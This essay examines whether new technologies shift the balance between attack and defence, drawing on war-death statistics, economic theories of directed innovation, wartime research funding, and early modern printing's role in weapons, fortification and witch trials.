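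The follow-up essay *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* describes a different mechanism, which works even if the attacker has nothing to lose. In the nineteenth century an assassin had to get close to an American president. Accurate long-range rifles that anyone can buy removed that need, but no great wave of assassinations followed, because guards protected presidents with armoured cars and bulletproof glass. Forecasters who extend the attacker's trend and assume that no one else will adapt will overestimate the damage. If $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will pay for any effective defence that costs less than the carrier, so the drones will cost it at most $10 billion.

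One reader objected that this argument assumes that a cheap enough defence exists, which is what it needs to prove. Another thought it worked for slow changes but not for fast ones, since defenders may have no time to adapt to a large, sudden shift. Counting deaths also leaves out the cost of defence. If a navy spends $5 billion guarding a carrier from $10,000 of drones and loses no sailors, the death count does not change, yet attack has plainly become much cheaper relative to defence. Tabarrok's own figures include a cost of this kind. US military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4% a year between 1980 and 2020, or nearly fivefold in total. He regards this as roughly in line with the growth of the online economy it protects.

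### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, apply similar reasoning to AI. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, because new methods have to be turned into products and organisations have to change how they work before they benefit. They want governments to prepare for catastrophic risks mainly by building resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

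Slow adoption doesn't protect people against criminals, even if it might reassure workers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. An attacker doesn't have to wait for a company to reorganise, so their case about misuse depends on the offence–defence balance and on how much people invest in protection.

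Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is software that hunts for flaws in other software. Programs called fuzzers feed a system huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. They have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Fuzzers became mainly a tool for defenders, who had better access to the systems they were testing and more money to spend on it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that not every such change went smoothly. When the first internet worms spread, the balance between attackers and defenders was briefly "completely upset", and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think AI could upset the balance again, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are in real danger.

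This optimism is conditional. Protection kept pace with hackers because companies improved their browsers and operating systems and paid people to report flaws, and Narayanan and Kapoor complain that the American government has done too little of this kind of work for AI. In his slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sums up readiness for catastrophic risks with the words "We have work to do but we're on track."

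The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the first essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict limits govern how fast it can improve. Speed matters because defenders had years to work in nearly all the historical cases of successful adaptation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that research meant to protect people can also shift the balance between attack and defence in unpredictable ways, because tools for finding software flaws may help attackers exploit them.

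### What war deaths measure

Many of Tabarrok's critics accept his chart but deny that it measures the offence–defence balance. In a comment on the essay, Ben Stewart listed changes in that balance that the chart does not show. Cannon made castles nearly useless. Machine guns and barbed wire then gave defenders a large advantage in the First World War, and tanks helped attackers again. Stewart thought deaths per head depended on too many other things to be a useful measure.

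Cullen O'Keefe made the point more precisely in his reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*. The balance is a relation between two particular opponents, usually over a particular territory, rather than a condition of the whole world like the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Strong defences don't always mean fewer deaths, since they can make a war last longer, as they did in the First World War. Governments can also misjudge the balance. Another commenter, Matthew Rendall, cited the political scientist Stephen Van Evera's view that states' beliefs about the balance do more to cause wars than the actual balance does.

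O'Keefe suggested using territory to judge whether attack has become easier, because strong states should absorb weak ones when it is. Russia, Canada, China and the United States together control about 30% of the world's land, and he is 99% confident that the four strongest groups of 100,000 years ago controlled far less than 1%. That looks like a long shift towards attack, although better roads, ships and record-keeping would also let a government hold more land without making conquest any easier.

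He also argued against averaging over centuries, because people wiped out by an invader gain nothing if the balance recovers fifty years later. A commenter called johnburidan gave the example of the Mongols, whose advances in logistics kept them ahead of their enemies for about sixty years.

These objections are convincing against the claim in the title of Tabarrok's essay, since the balance has often changed. But Stewart granted that the essay gives good support to a different claim, that such changes are not the main influence on how often wars happen or how bad they are. This second claim matters more to anyone interested in realised harm.

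### A few enormous wars

Can anyone tell whether the death rate has a trend at all? War deaths are so uneven that a handful of conflicts account for most of them. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, studied the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018). He found that the sizes of the larger wars roughly follow a power law:

chance that a war kills more than x people ∝ x^(−0.53)

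Under this rule, wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare, because 10^0.53 is about 3.4. For every 34 wars that each kill about 10,000 people, there will be about 10 that each kill 100,000 and 3 that each kill a million. The 34 wars kill 340,000 people in total, the 10 kill a million and the 3 kill three million. The average for any period therefore depends mostly on whether it includes a giant war.

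That makes a trend very hard to detect. Suppose a war on the scale of the Second World War breaks out at random about once every fifty years. The chance of getting through eighty years without one is about 20%, so it would not be very surprising that none has happened since 1945, even if the danger had never changed. Clauset, using much more careful models, also found that both the violent decades before 1945 and the long peace afterwards are consistent with constant risks, and that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

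Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016), analysed about two thousand years of wars and found no statistical support for a decline either. They added that the average severity of past wars probably understates the true average, since the sample is unlikely to include the worst possible wars. But HumanProgress mentions a 2018 analysis by two Norwegian mathematicians that did find a trend, with a turning point at the Vietnam War.

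Clauset's result is a problem for Pinker, whose account of the period since 1945 depends on a real decline. It is nearly as much of a problem for Tabarrok, because the data are so noisy that a substantial rise or fall could go undetected. Failing to find a trend is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

The peaks may matter more than the average. O'Keefe, judging by eye from the same chart, noticed that conflicts killing more than 100 people per 100,000 do not appear before 1600 and then appear several times a century, as one would expect if weapons had become more destructive after allowing for defences. One of his readers suggested instead that wars had come to involve more of the world at once, without becoming more destructive for those caught up in them. The English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the country's people but hardly affected the world's death rate, because most of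 the world was not involved. The world wars killed a smaller share of the population in many of the countries that fought, but a large part of the world was fighting at the same time. This explanation is only mildly reassuring about the risk of a global catastrophe.

### Weapons nobody has used

The pseudonymous writer gwern raised a different objection in the comments on Tabarrok's essay. Physicists have no serious doubt that a state could build bombs of several gigatons, or "salted" bombs that leave long-lasting radioactive fallout over huge areas, at a modest cost relative to its economy. No government has used such a bomb because no sane government has a use for one. A chart of past deaths cannot show this danger. Fewer than ten states have ever been in a position to consider using such a bomb, so the fact that billions of people have lived without anyone doing so is not reassuring.

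In 1961 the Soviet Union tested a single nuclear bomb with a yield of at least 50 million tons of TNT. By Morris's figures, that was about 70 times as much as the US Eighth Air Force dropped on Germany in three years. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and is now around 12,000. States have used two nuclear weapons in war, both in August 1945.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could distort the picture. Suppose a full nuclear war would kill two billion people and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. The expected toll is then two million deaths a year, about eight times what organised violence caused in 2025. Yet there is a 92% chance that eighty years would pass without such a war, and the chart would then show none of those deaths. The record is strong evidence against a yearly chance as high as 5%, which would have left less than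 a 2% chance of avoiding such a war for this long. A yearly chance of 1% would have left about a 45% chance, so the absence of a nuclear war so far does little to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

Defenders of the optimistic view can answer that deterrence, treaties and telephone lines between capitals are also protections, and that they are part of the reason there has been no nuclear war in eighty years. That is fair, but a vaccine or a trench still protects people after the threat has arrived, whereas deterrence has to succeed every time.

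The record is even less informative about disasters that would leave no survivors. Suppose 100 planets each face a 1% risk of extinction every year. After a century, about 37 would still have inhabitants, and historians on all 37 would find that their species had never gone extinct. Historians on a perfectly safe planet would find the same, so humanity's survival does not show whether it has been safe or lucky.

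This argument applies fully only to complete extinction. A war or epidemic that killed a tenth of humanity in a year would leave billions of witnesses today, and would have left hundreds of millions in 1600. If catastrophes come in all sizes, with smaller ones more common, then the absence of any war that bad since 1400 is some evidence that the largest were unlikely too. That absence would be much weaker evidence about a weapon that either fails or kills nearly everyone, such as a germ that dies out quickly unless it spreads well enough to reach the whole world.

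## The view that funding and institutions decide the direction

People who hold the third view think an accelerant speeds up whatever work somebody pays for, so it is a mistake to ask whether it naturally helps attackers or defenders. If governments hire most chemists to make explosives, explosives will improve fastest, and if they hire them to make drugs, drugs will. Any bias then comes from budgets, law and rivalry between states, and the same science could have had different results under different institutions.

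### Directed technical change

The economist Daron Acemoglu of MIT set out a theory of this kind in *Directed Technical Change*. Inventors tend to choose work that pays. An invention with more potential users earns more, which Acemoglu calls the market size effect. Scarce things also fetch high prices, so it pays to invent ways of making better use of them, which he calls the price effect.

Some of the best evidence concerns vaccines and drugs. Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, describes Amy Finkelstein's study of three American policies that made vaccines more profitable. In 1986 the government protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 it recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, began paying the full cost of flu vaccination. Clinical trials of these vaccines became 2.5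 times as likely. Finkelstein found no matching rise in patents, perhaps because the necessary knowledge already existed. In a separate study, Acemoglu and Joshua Linn used the ageing of the baby boomers to predict demand for different drugs, and found that a 1% larger market went with 4% more new non-generic drugs.

Laws and prices can also steer research away from protection even when no one intends harm. American patents last for a fixed term, and trials of treatments for late-stage cancer finish sooner than trials of prevention. Late-stage treatments therefore leave firms more years of profit, so firms do more work on them. Acemoglu estimates that preventive technologies give about 60% more healthy life per dollar than curative ones, yet firms charge about 170% above cost for curative technologies and only 46% for preventive ones. He calls these markup estimates only suggestive.

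His model also explains why an early push can have lasting effects. Suppose a government can buy security either as missiles or as shelters (an invented case, since Acemoglu applies the model to energy, health care and automation). In the long run,

shelter technology ÷ missile technology ∝ (shelter market ÷ missile market)^k

where k = (σ − 1) ÷ (1 − δσ). Here σ measures how easily buyers can switch between the two, and δ measures how much past advances in a field help later ones. If σ is 1.5 and past advances give no help, k is 0.5, and doubling the relative market for shelters makes shelter technology about 41% more advanced relative to missiles. If δ is 0.5, k is 2, and the same doubling makes it four times as advanced. When switching is hard, σ falls below 1 and the price effect wins. After the Dust Bowl ruined soils in the American Midwest, for example, agricultural research turned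 towards the crops that had suffered most.

### Who controls a technology

Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson made the broader case in their book *Power and Progress* (2023). They reject what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that better technology automatically makes workers better off. Le Grand Continent's *The Future Of AI Depends On The Choices We Make* (2024), the text of a lecture by Acemoglu, gives the example of medieval windmills. The mills made some tasks ten or even twenty times as productive, but landowners monopolised them and peasants gained very little.

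The cotton gin, a machine for cleaning raw cotton, helped make the American South the world's largest cotton exporter. To get more labour, planters moved large numbers of enslaved people to new plantations further south, where conditions for most of them became worse. Nobody designed the gin to hurt people, but it made slavery more profitable because the law allowed it. If workers had been free to change employers, the same demand for labour might have raised their wages.

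These two cases are about who gains from an invention. Acemoglu and Johnson (2023), in *Rebalancing AI*, look at which inventions people make by comparing periods of industrial history. Henry Ford's factories automated a lot of work but also created new jobs for machine operators, designers and clerks. After about 1970, American firms kept automating but created fewer new tasks, especially for people without degrees. Acemoglu and Johnson think AI is following this later pattern, partly because researchers have made matching human abilities their goal. They want governments to change the tax rules and fund tools that help workers instead.

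Their evidence is about wages. It makes it plausible that budgets and laws also determine how much effort goes into weapons, but confirming this would take a more direct test.

### One wartime office, a bomb and a drug

During the Second World War, a single American office organised research on both weapons and medicine. The economists Gross and Sampat (2022) describe how it worked in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*. In June 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee for weapons research. A year later the committee became part of a larger Office of Scientific Research and Development, which also had a medical arm. Disease had killed more American servicemen than wounds had in nearly every earlier war, yet the medical arm received only a tenth as much money as the weapons arm. Bush had been reluctant to take on medicine because he thought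 doctors were unusually prone to feuds.

The office spent over $536 million in total. Gross and Sampat give figures for some of its main programmes:

| Programme | Contracts | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 183 | $156.9 million | Over 100 kinds of radar system |
| Atomic fission | 100 | $14.4 million | Handed to the Army in 1943 |
| Malaria | 78 | $4.8 million | The drug chloroquine |
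| Penicillin from mould | 36 | $2.4 million | Enough for Allied troops and civilians |
| Synthetic penicillin | 18 | $0.4 million | No workable process during the war |

(Elsewhere they put the fission contracts at $19 million.)

Alexander Fleming reported in 1929 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing. Ten years later a team at Oxford purified the substance responsible, penicillin, but could not make enough to test it on people. Howard Florey, a member of the team, went to the United States for help in 1941. The wartime office persuaded reluctant drug companies to take part, arranged for them to share information without breaking competition law, and organised trials on more than 10,000 patients. The companies and other government agencies paid for most of the factories. Monthly output rose from 40 million units in 1942 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945. One patient needed about a million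 units, so this was enough to treat nearly 650,000 patients a month, up from 40.

Work on the bomb began with similarly modest sums. Nobody knew which way of making the nuclear explosive would succeed, so the office pursued five at once. In December 1942 its researchers in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction, but their apparatus would have taken 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb. The Army's Manhattan Project solved that problem by spending heavily on production. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the total from 1942 to 1945 at $1.89 billion. The Los Alamos laboratory and the budget line for research and development together received less than 8% of it, and most of the rest went on plants to make uranium and plutonium.

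The histories of the atomic bomb and penicillin support the view that funding does much to decide the direction of technology. Physicists discovered fission at the end of 1938, and the United States tested a bomb less than seven years later. Penicillin reached mass production about sixteen years after Fleming's report, although the last stage took only four years once a government had made it a priority. Part of the earlier delay was scientific, since nobody had purified the drug before 1939. The bomb got its money quickly because American officials feared that Germany was building one too. The economic historian Philip Hoffman similarly cites rivalry in explaining why European rulers spent so much on guns.

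The comparison also shows that a small budget can buy a lot of protection. Gross and Sampat (2025) calculate in *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* that the whole medical programme cost about as much as four hours of American military operations. Its record during the war was mixed, but in the 1950s and 1960s companies introduced significantly more new drugs in the categories it had supported. Research on subjects such as antibiotics and steroids, which had been small before 1940, also grew rapidly.

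### Did the money change the direction for good?

*America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) examines whether wartime spending still affected what researchers did after the war ended. Gross and Sampat matched inventions from 2,254 contracts with American patents from 1920 to 1979. They then compared clusters by the share of their 1940s patents that the office had funded. Each cluster was one field of technology in one county, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of MIT.

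Before the war, the heavily and lightly funded clusters grew at similar rates. Patenting in the heavily funded ones jumped during the war, fell back, and then grew for decades. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters produced 40% to 50% more patents a year than those with no funding. The office did not choose its contractors at random, but the similar growth before 1940 makes it less likely that it simply picked places that were about to grow faster anyway. Some of the gap may come from inventors moving to the heavily funded clusters, which would not add to the national total.

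Gross and Sampat also compared the United States with other countries. In the quarter of fields where the office had funded the largest share of patents, American patenting had grown over 50% more than foreign patenting by 1970. American invention had shifted towards electronics and communications, and the shift lasted. This is strong evidence that a government can redirect research and that the change can last after the funding ends. It is less informative about harm, since a patented radio circuit could be used in a missile or an ambulance.

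Some governments still fund much more military than medical research. In the early 2020s, defence took roughly half of the American federal budget for research and development, and health roughly a quarter. In the European Union, defence took less than a tenth of government research budgets. The American figures exaggerate the imbalance, because much of the military money pays for testing and finishing weapons, while drug companies spend heavily on their own medical research. Even so, the difference between the United States and Europe is hard to attribute to technology, since both have access to much the same science.

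### Why the same weapon has different effects

Budgets influence which technologies exist, and scholars of international relations have asked whether politics also determines what those technologies do. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) starts from the problem that a state which arms to protect itself may frighten its neighbours into arming too. The severity of this problem depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Even if attack is easier, a government that sees its neighbour buying only fortress guns has less reason for alarm. The danger is greatest when attack is easier and every army looks as though it is preparing to attack.

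Keir Lieber was more sceptical about the role of technology. His *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000) tested the usual rule that greater mobility helps attackers and greater firepower helps defenders. He looked at railways, the artillery and small arms of the decades before 1914, tanks and nuclear weapons, and found that neither the outcomes of wars nor leaders' decisions to start them reliably followed the rule. Railways make armies more mobile, but they can favour the defender, whose trains run all the way to the front, while an invader has to leave its trains behind if the defender has torn up the track. Nuclear weapons are a harder case for sceptics, because the ability to retaliate probably did make the superpowers more cautious. But the superpowers still raced to build more of them.

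Like O'Keefe, The Course Correct denies that there is one balance for the whole world. It adds that even between the same two countries, the ratio depends on what the attacker wants. A defender may easily hold half of a mountainous country, but defending all of it would spread a small population too thinly. Each pair of rivals also has two ratios, because either could attack.

Suppose country A must spend 3 to attack for every 1 that B spends on defence, while B needs to spend only 1 to attack for every 6 that A spends on defence. Multiplying the two ratios gives 3 × 1/6 = 0.5. A product below 1 means that both countries are relatively better at attacking. A is bad at attacking but even worse at defending, so in a crisis it may want to strike first. If A builds fortifications that raise the second ratio to 1, without changing its weapons or the cost of using them, the product rises to 3 and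 both countries have more reason to stay on the defensive.

This is a good objection to labelling a whole technology "offence-dominant", but it does not show that technology is unimportant. A new weapon can shift the ratios in the same direction in every conflict, even if they differ from one conflict to the next.

### Advancing protection first

If money can change the direction of research, people could try to develop protections before the weapons they are meant to stop. Bostrom called this differential technological development, the principle that society should slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that reduce the danger. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), proposing to favour technologies that make a risky one safer, protect people against it, or do the same job with less risk. A vaccine made without growing a live,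 dangerous virus would be an example of the last kind.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related programme called defensive acceleration in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). It includes cleaner indoor air, faster vaccine development and more secure software. Buterin particularly favours protections that do not require a powerful authority to decide who deserves them, such as an air filter that removes viruses for everyone in the room. The idea has since spread to AI companies, and OpenAI describes its Rosalind Biodefense project as a way to advance defensive acceleration in biology.

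The vaccine study gives some reason to think this can work, since fairly ordinary changes in insurance and liability led to more trials. This approach also has an advantage over banning research, because a country can pay for better ventilation without getting its rivals to agree.

The Course Correct supports careful efforts of this kind but warns that defences can provoke an attack or make one possible. Missile defence is the standard example. Suppose a country has 100 interceptors that each stop one missile, and its rival has 1,000 missiles. If the rival fires them all, 900 get through, so the interceptors are nearly useless. But if the country strikes first and destroys 900 missiles, the interceptors can stop the remaining 100. The rival therefore has good reason to see them as part of a plan to attack, and may build more missiles or fire early in a crisis.

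A defence against one enemy can help another. In an imagined case from The Course Correct, a country builds impenetrable walls along its borders with two neighbours. One neighbour has a stock of highly infectious germs, which it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls remove that fear. A vaccine that a government gave only to its own population could have the same effect, because the government could then release the disease more safely. Sharing the vaccine would avoid this, as would protections such as clean air that are hard to turn into preparations for war. Protective research is therefore more likely to make people safer when it is open and useful to everyone, though open publication can help attackers too.

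### When the money is not enough

The third view is weak in one respect: some discoveries may be inherently easier to turn into weapons, whoever funds them. The effort to synthesize penicillin had government backing, leading companies and scientists who promised results within months, but it failed, although what they learned helped others make new forms of penicillin in the 1950s. The atomic bomb is a more serious case, because the United States built one in a few years, but decades of spending since then have not produced a reliable shield against a large nuclear attack.

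Acemoglu's own model allows for this, because the direction of research in it depends on how productive scientists are in each field as well as on the size of the market. In the earlier example of missiles and shelters, with σ at 1.5, if a scientist working on missiles achieves twice as much as one working on shelters, the market for shelters would have to be eight times as large for the two technologies to end up equally advanced. This figure depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for weapons. But the example shows that equal funding need not lead to equal progress, and that correcting a natural bias might be very expensive for funders.

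Sometimes a funder cannot support one use of a technology without enabling another. Ammonia synthesis gave farmers fertiliser and armies explosives, so even if funders had paid only for the peaceful use, armies could still have used the knowledge.

Rivalry creates a different difficulty. American officials paid for the bomb because they thought Germany might build it first, and German officials could have reasoned the same way. If every government would rather spend on medicine but none dares to fall behind in weapons, the bias does come from budgets, as the third view holds, but no single government can safely remove it. Rivals would need treaties, alliances or some other way to reassure each other, which is why The Course Correct emphasises statecraft so heavily.

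Control over funding also matters less as weapons become cheaper. Only a rich state could have paid $1.89 billion for the Manhattan Project in the 1940s, so a few officials decided whether it happened. If an accelerant lets someone with $10,000 build a comparable weapon, there will be no large budget to redirect. Governments could still pay for protection against the weapon, but they would no longer decide whether someone builds it.

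## Printing in Europe, 1450 to 1800: guns, witch trials and medicine

Printing is the earliest of the precedents. Printers mostly copied what people already knew, so printing is a good test of what cheap copying does by itself. By 1500 printers had set up presses in about 200 European cities, and books cost about a third of what they had in 1450. Prices then fell slowly, and Dutch books took another three centuries to halve in price. If cheap books did much to change war or medicine, some sign of it should appear in the sixteenth century.

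### What presses did for cities

Dittmar found that cities that got presses early grew faster in the sixteenth century than similar cities without them. The estimated advantage is about 20 percentage points in a simple comparison of averages and 78 points with the method based on distance from Mainz.

Much of the gain seems to have come through trade. From 1478 printers sold arithmetic textbooks that taught future merchants to work out interest, profit shares and exchange rates. Ports with presses did especially well. This growth didn't directly kill or protect anyone, and a richer city could spend its money on cannon or hospitals.

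Zhao (2023) doubts the distance method in *Rethinking “Distance From”*. In Zhao's simulations, distance from a chosen point often seems to predict how an idea spread, even when the idea had a different centre or none at all. Dittmar also measured distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, but only distance from Mainz had a significant effect on growth. That is somewhat reassuring, but the 78-point figure is still too uncertain to rely on. The simple comparison does not depend on Mainz, but it is weaker evidence that printing caused the growth.

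### The price of a cannon

Nobody recorded how productive a Renaissance gun foundry was, but account books do record what guns cost. Hoffman (2011), in *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence*, used those prices to estimate how quickly gunmakers improved. If makers compete and anyone can enter the trade, the price of a gun should stay close to the cost of making it. So

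productivity growth = growth in the cost of inputs − growth in the price of the gun

If the labour, metal and fuel that go into a cannon become 1% more expensive each year, but the price of the cannon rises by only 0.4%, cannon makers must be getting about 0.6% more cannon out of the same inputs every year. After a century at that rate, a cannon would take about 55% as much labour and material as before.

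| Weapon | Years | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt handguns | 1399–1431 | 3.0% |
| English artillery | 1382–1439 | 1.4% |
| French artillery | 1463–1785 | 0.6% |
| French muskets | 1475–1792 | 0.1% |
| English pistols | 1556–1706 | 0.8% |
| English muskets | 1620–1678 | 0.6% |

The real cost of French artillery fell by about 85% between 1463 and 1785, equivalent to productivity growth of 0.6% a year. Before the Industrial Revolution, productivity in a large part of the economy seldom grew by more than 0.1% a year over long periods. At that rate, the cost would have fallen by a little over a quarter. Some of the fall came from a switch in the seventeenth century from bronze to cast iron, which cost a quarter to a third as much per kilogram.

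The estimates rest on few prices. When Hoffman checked the English figures by comparing guns with spades, which also needed metal, wood and skilled work, he had ten prices for artillery and seven for muskets. The comparison gave even faster growth, however. The method also misses improvements in quality. French muskets hardly became cheaper to make, but they became much better. By Hoffman's estimate, a French infantryman of 1750 could fire ten times as many successful shots a minute as one of 1600, thanks to the flintlock, the ramrod, the paper cartridge and the bayonet. (The bayonet counts because it let armies replace their pikemen with men who had guns.)

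The two fastest rates in the table come from before Gutenberg. Metalworkers in Frankfurt were learning to cast handguns with less copper, which was risky when guns often blew up. They learned by making guns, since there were no printed books to learn from. Printing therefore cannot have started the rapid improvement of European firearms.

Printing might still have helped to sustain the growth. A new weapon usually improves fastest at the beginning, so growth would probably have slowed after 1439 with or without printing, and books may have kept it from slowing further. Hoffman's figures are not enough to tell, because no series has enough prices from both before and after 1450 to compare the same weapon. The English artillery prices stop in 1439, the pistol prices begin in 1556, and the French artillery prices start in 1463, only seven years before Paris got its first press.

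### A contest among rulers

In his own explanation, which has little to do with books, Hoffman compares European war to a tournament in which the winner takes a prize and the losers get nothing. Kings and princes grew up expecting to win glory in battle, and the rulers of the larger states risked little personally if they lost. They taxed heavily and spent the money on guns, forts and ships. Even in 1752, a year of peace, the French government spent between 3% and 7% of national income on its armed forces. After each war the losers copied the winner's weapons and tactics, so the next war began with better ones.

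A later article, *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, adds that rivalry alone was not enough to keep improving gunpowder weapons. Armies learned by using them, so rulers had to keep fighting with them. In Japan, the Tokugawa shoguns defeated their rivals and ended the contest. China's main enemies were nomads on horseback, against whom early guns were of little use. Indian rulers fought each other often but found it politically difficult to raise taxes.

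Eloranta (2016), reviewing Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, finds the argument persuasive but thinks Hoffman neglects how governments paid for war. The Dutch and British had a large advantage because they could borrow cheaply from their own merchants. Eloranta also doubts that Hoffman's model replaces explanations based on geography and natural resources.

China had both gunpowder and printing centuries before Europe did. Yet in the early seventeenth century a Chinese musket cost three to nine times as much, relative to food, as a French or English one, though Hoffman's estimate rests on only two Chinese prices. If printing were the main cause of better guns, China should have been ahead. The comparison is imperfect, because Chinese printers mostly carved whole pages into wooden blocks instead of setting movable type. Still, it fits the view that funding and rivalry determine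 which work a technology like printing speeds up.

### Manuals for gunners and builders

Printers sold a great deal of military advice. In 1537 the mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia published *Nova scientia*, a book on the flight of cannonballs. He wrote that he had once burned his papers on gunnery because he was ashamed to improve such a destructive art, but changed his mind when an Ottoman attack seemed likely. His book probably did less damage than he feared. Its claim that a gun shoots farthest at 45 degrees ignored air resistance, and the guns of the time were so inconsistent that two shots with the same charge could land far apart.

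Drill was easier to teach from a page. Jacob de Gheyn's *Exercise of Armes* (1607) showed how to handle firearms and pikes in 117 engravings, one for each movement, and came out in several languages. A sergeant who could not read could still follow the pictures. Books like this may well have spread Dutch drill methods faster than travelling officers alone would have, but nobody has measured the effect.

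The main protection against cannon was a new kind of fortress, with low, thick walls and angled bastions that let defenders fire along every stretch of wall. Carter (2013), in *Defending Renaissance Italy*, traces this design, which historians call the *trace italienne*, to mid-fifteenth-century Italy. Demand grew after 1494, when a French army with modern guns invaded Italy and within hours brought down walls that had stood for centuries.

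Printed books on fortification became common only from about 1560, decades after Italian towns had begun building bastions. Carter suggests that engineers delayed publishing because they kept revising their designs and feared that rivals would steal them. One engineer, Alghisi, complained that colleagues had given away his idea for a star-shaped fortress. In the meantime, the knowledge spread through manuscripts, conferences and engineers looking for work. Once the books appeared, governments depended less on a few famous designers.

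So printing came late to both artillery and fortification. The best evidence that military books mattered comes from outside Europe. In seventeenth-century China, emperors of two dynasties asked Jesuit missionaries to help them make better cannon. The Jesuits said they knew the subject only from books. Chinese founders did the casting, and Hoffman thinks they were at least as skilled as Europeans. They lacked information on how to design and test the guns, which the books supplied. Instructions were valuable there because the founders already had the tacit knowledge.

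Civilians bought guns too. Catherine Fletcher's *The Firearm Revolution* describes how militia service put handguns in the hands of farmers and bandits, and how fear of bandits then led other people to carry them. Some assassinations and robberies were easier with a pistol than with a knife. Even so, homicide in western Europe fell over these centuries, and Morris's war-making score rose less than fourfold between 1500 and 1800, compared with tenfold in the following century.

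### A handbook for witch-hunters

Persecution is the strongest case against printing. Europeans had believed in witches for centuries but had put few people on trial for witchcraft. Between about 1450 and 1750, courts across Europe prosecuted some 90,000 people for it and executed about 45,000.

In 1487 a printer in Speyer published the *Malleus maleficarum*, or "Hammer of Witches", by the Dominican friar and inquisitor Heinrich Kramer. Theologians had already developed the theory that witches belonged to a secret conspiracy with the devil, but few other people knew of it. Kramer combined this theory with advice to town judges as well as church inquisitors on how to find, question and convict witches, and he approved of torture and hearsay evidence. Nuremberg's council was consulting the book within two years. By 1650 printers had produced 28 editions, at a time when most books had only one.

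To test whether the book spread the trials, a team of sociologists collected data on 553 central European towns and cities from 1400 to 1679. About a quarter of them held a witch trial. For each city and year, the team recorded how many editions of the *Malleus* had appeared in the previous ten years, how near they were, whether neighbouring cities had held trials, and how well trade routes connected the city to others. They then estimated how each factor changed the odds that the city would hold its first trial.

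When the number of recent editions rose from its average of about one to nearly three, the odds of a city's first witch trial rose by about 30%. That would raise a given city's chance in a given year from roughly 1 in 1,000 to about 1.3 in 1,000. Recent trials nearby and strong trading connections also made a city more likely to start holding trials. The researchers concluded that officials learned the new theory from books and then gained confidence by watching their neighbours.

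The evidence about neighbours is more convincing than the evidence about books. The count of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year, so it cannot distinguish cities that had the book from cities that did not. Anything else that changed over the same years could produce the same pattern. Distance from the place of printing is a better test, but it made no difference. The researchers rightly reply that books travel well, and add that their measure is crude because nobody knows how many copies reached each city.

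Printers may also have been following demand. They issued no new editions of the *Malleus* between 1520 and 1574, and a large witch-hunt took place at Wiesensteig in 1562 and 1563, before reprinting resumed. The researchers reply that only five of the nine cities that printed the book held trials, and that three of those five held none after 1489. This reply is weak because printers sold to customers far away.

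Politics and religion also mattered. Self-governing cities had nearly six times the odds of starting trials, while members of the Hanseatic League, an alliance of northern trading cities, had 82% lower odds. Recent fighting between Catholics and Protestants raised the odds, though battles close to a city seem to have lowered them. Bad weather, which some historians think led people to look for scapegoats, had no clear effect. Hanseatic merchants could buy the same books as everyone else, so printing alone cannot explain where trials started. But without printing, one friar's theory probably could not have reached so many judges.

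### Did better books win?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari uses this history in *Nexus* (2024) to argue against the belief that more information leads people to the truth. He contrasts the success of the *Malleus* with Copernicus's 1543 book on the motion of the planets, whose first printing of about 400 copies did not sell out. In his account, printing helped both witch-hunters and scientists, and science advanced because scientists built institutions that looked for errors and corrected them.

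The general point is sound, though the contrast with Copernicus is a little unfair, since his book was a technical work for astronomers and many of them read it closely. The printed attacks on witch-hunting support the point. In 1563 the physician Johann Weyer argued in *De praestigiis daemonum* that many women who confessed to witchcraft were ill or deluded and needed a doctor. His book went through several editions. In 1580 the French jurist Jean Bodin answered with a popular book that demanded harsh punishment and accused Weyer of helping the devil.

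Friedrich Spee, a Jesuit priest, made a stronger case in *Cautio criminalis* (1631), which he published anonymously. He wrote that almost anyone would confess under torture and name others, whom the courts would then torture too. The number of witches found therefore depended on how hard the judges looked. The argument persuaded at least one important reader, Johann Philipp von Schönborn, who stopped the trials in his territories when he became a prince-bishop.

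Weyer's book came 76 years after the *Malleus* and Spee's 144 years after it. The worst decades of persecution fell between Weyer's book and Spee's, so publishing the counter-argument was not enough to end the trials. Trials declined mainly when higher courts and central governments took cases away from frightened local judges and demanded better evidence. The press let critics reach those officials, but the officials could still ignore them.

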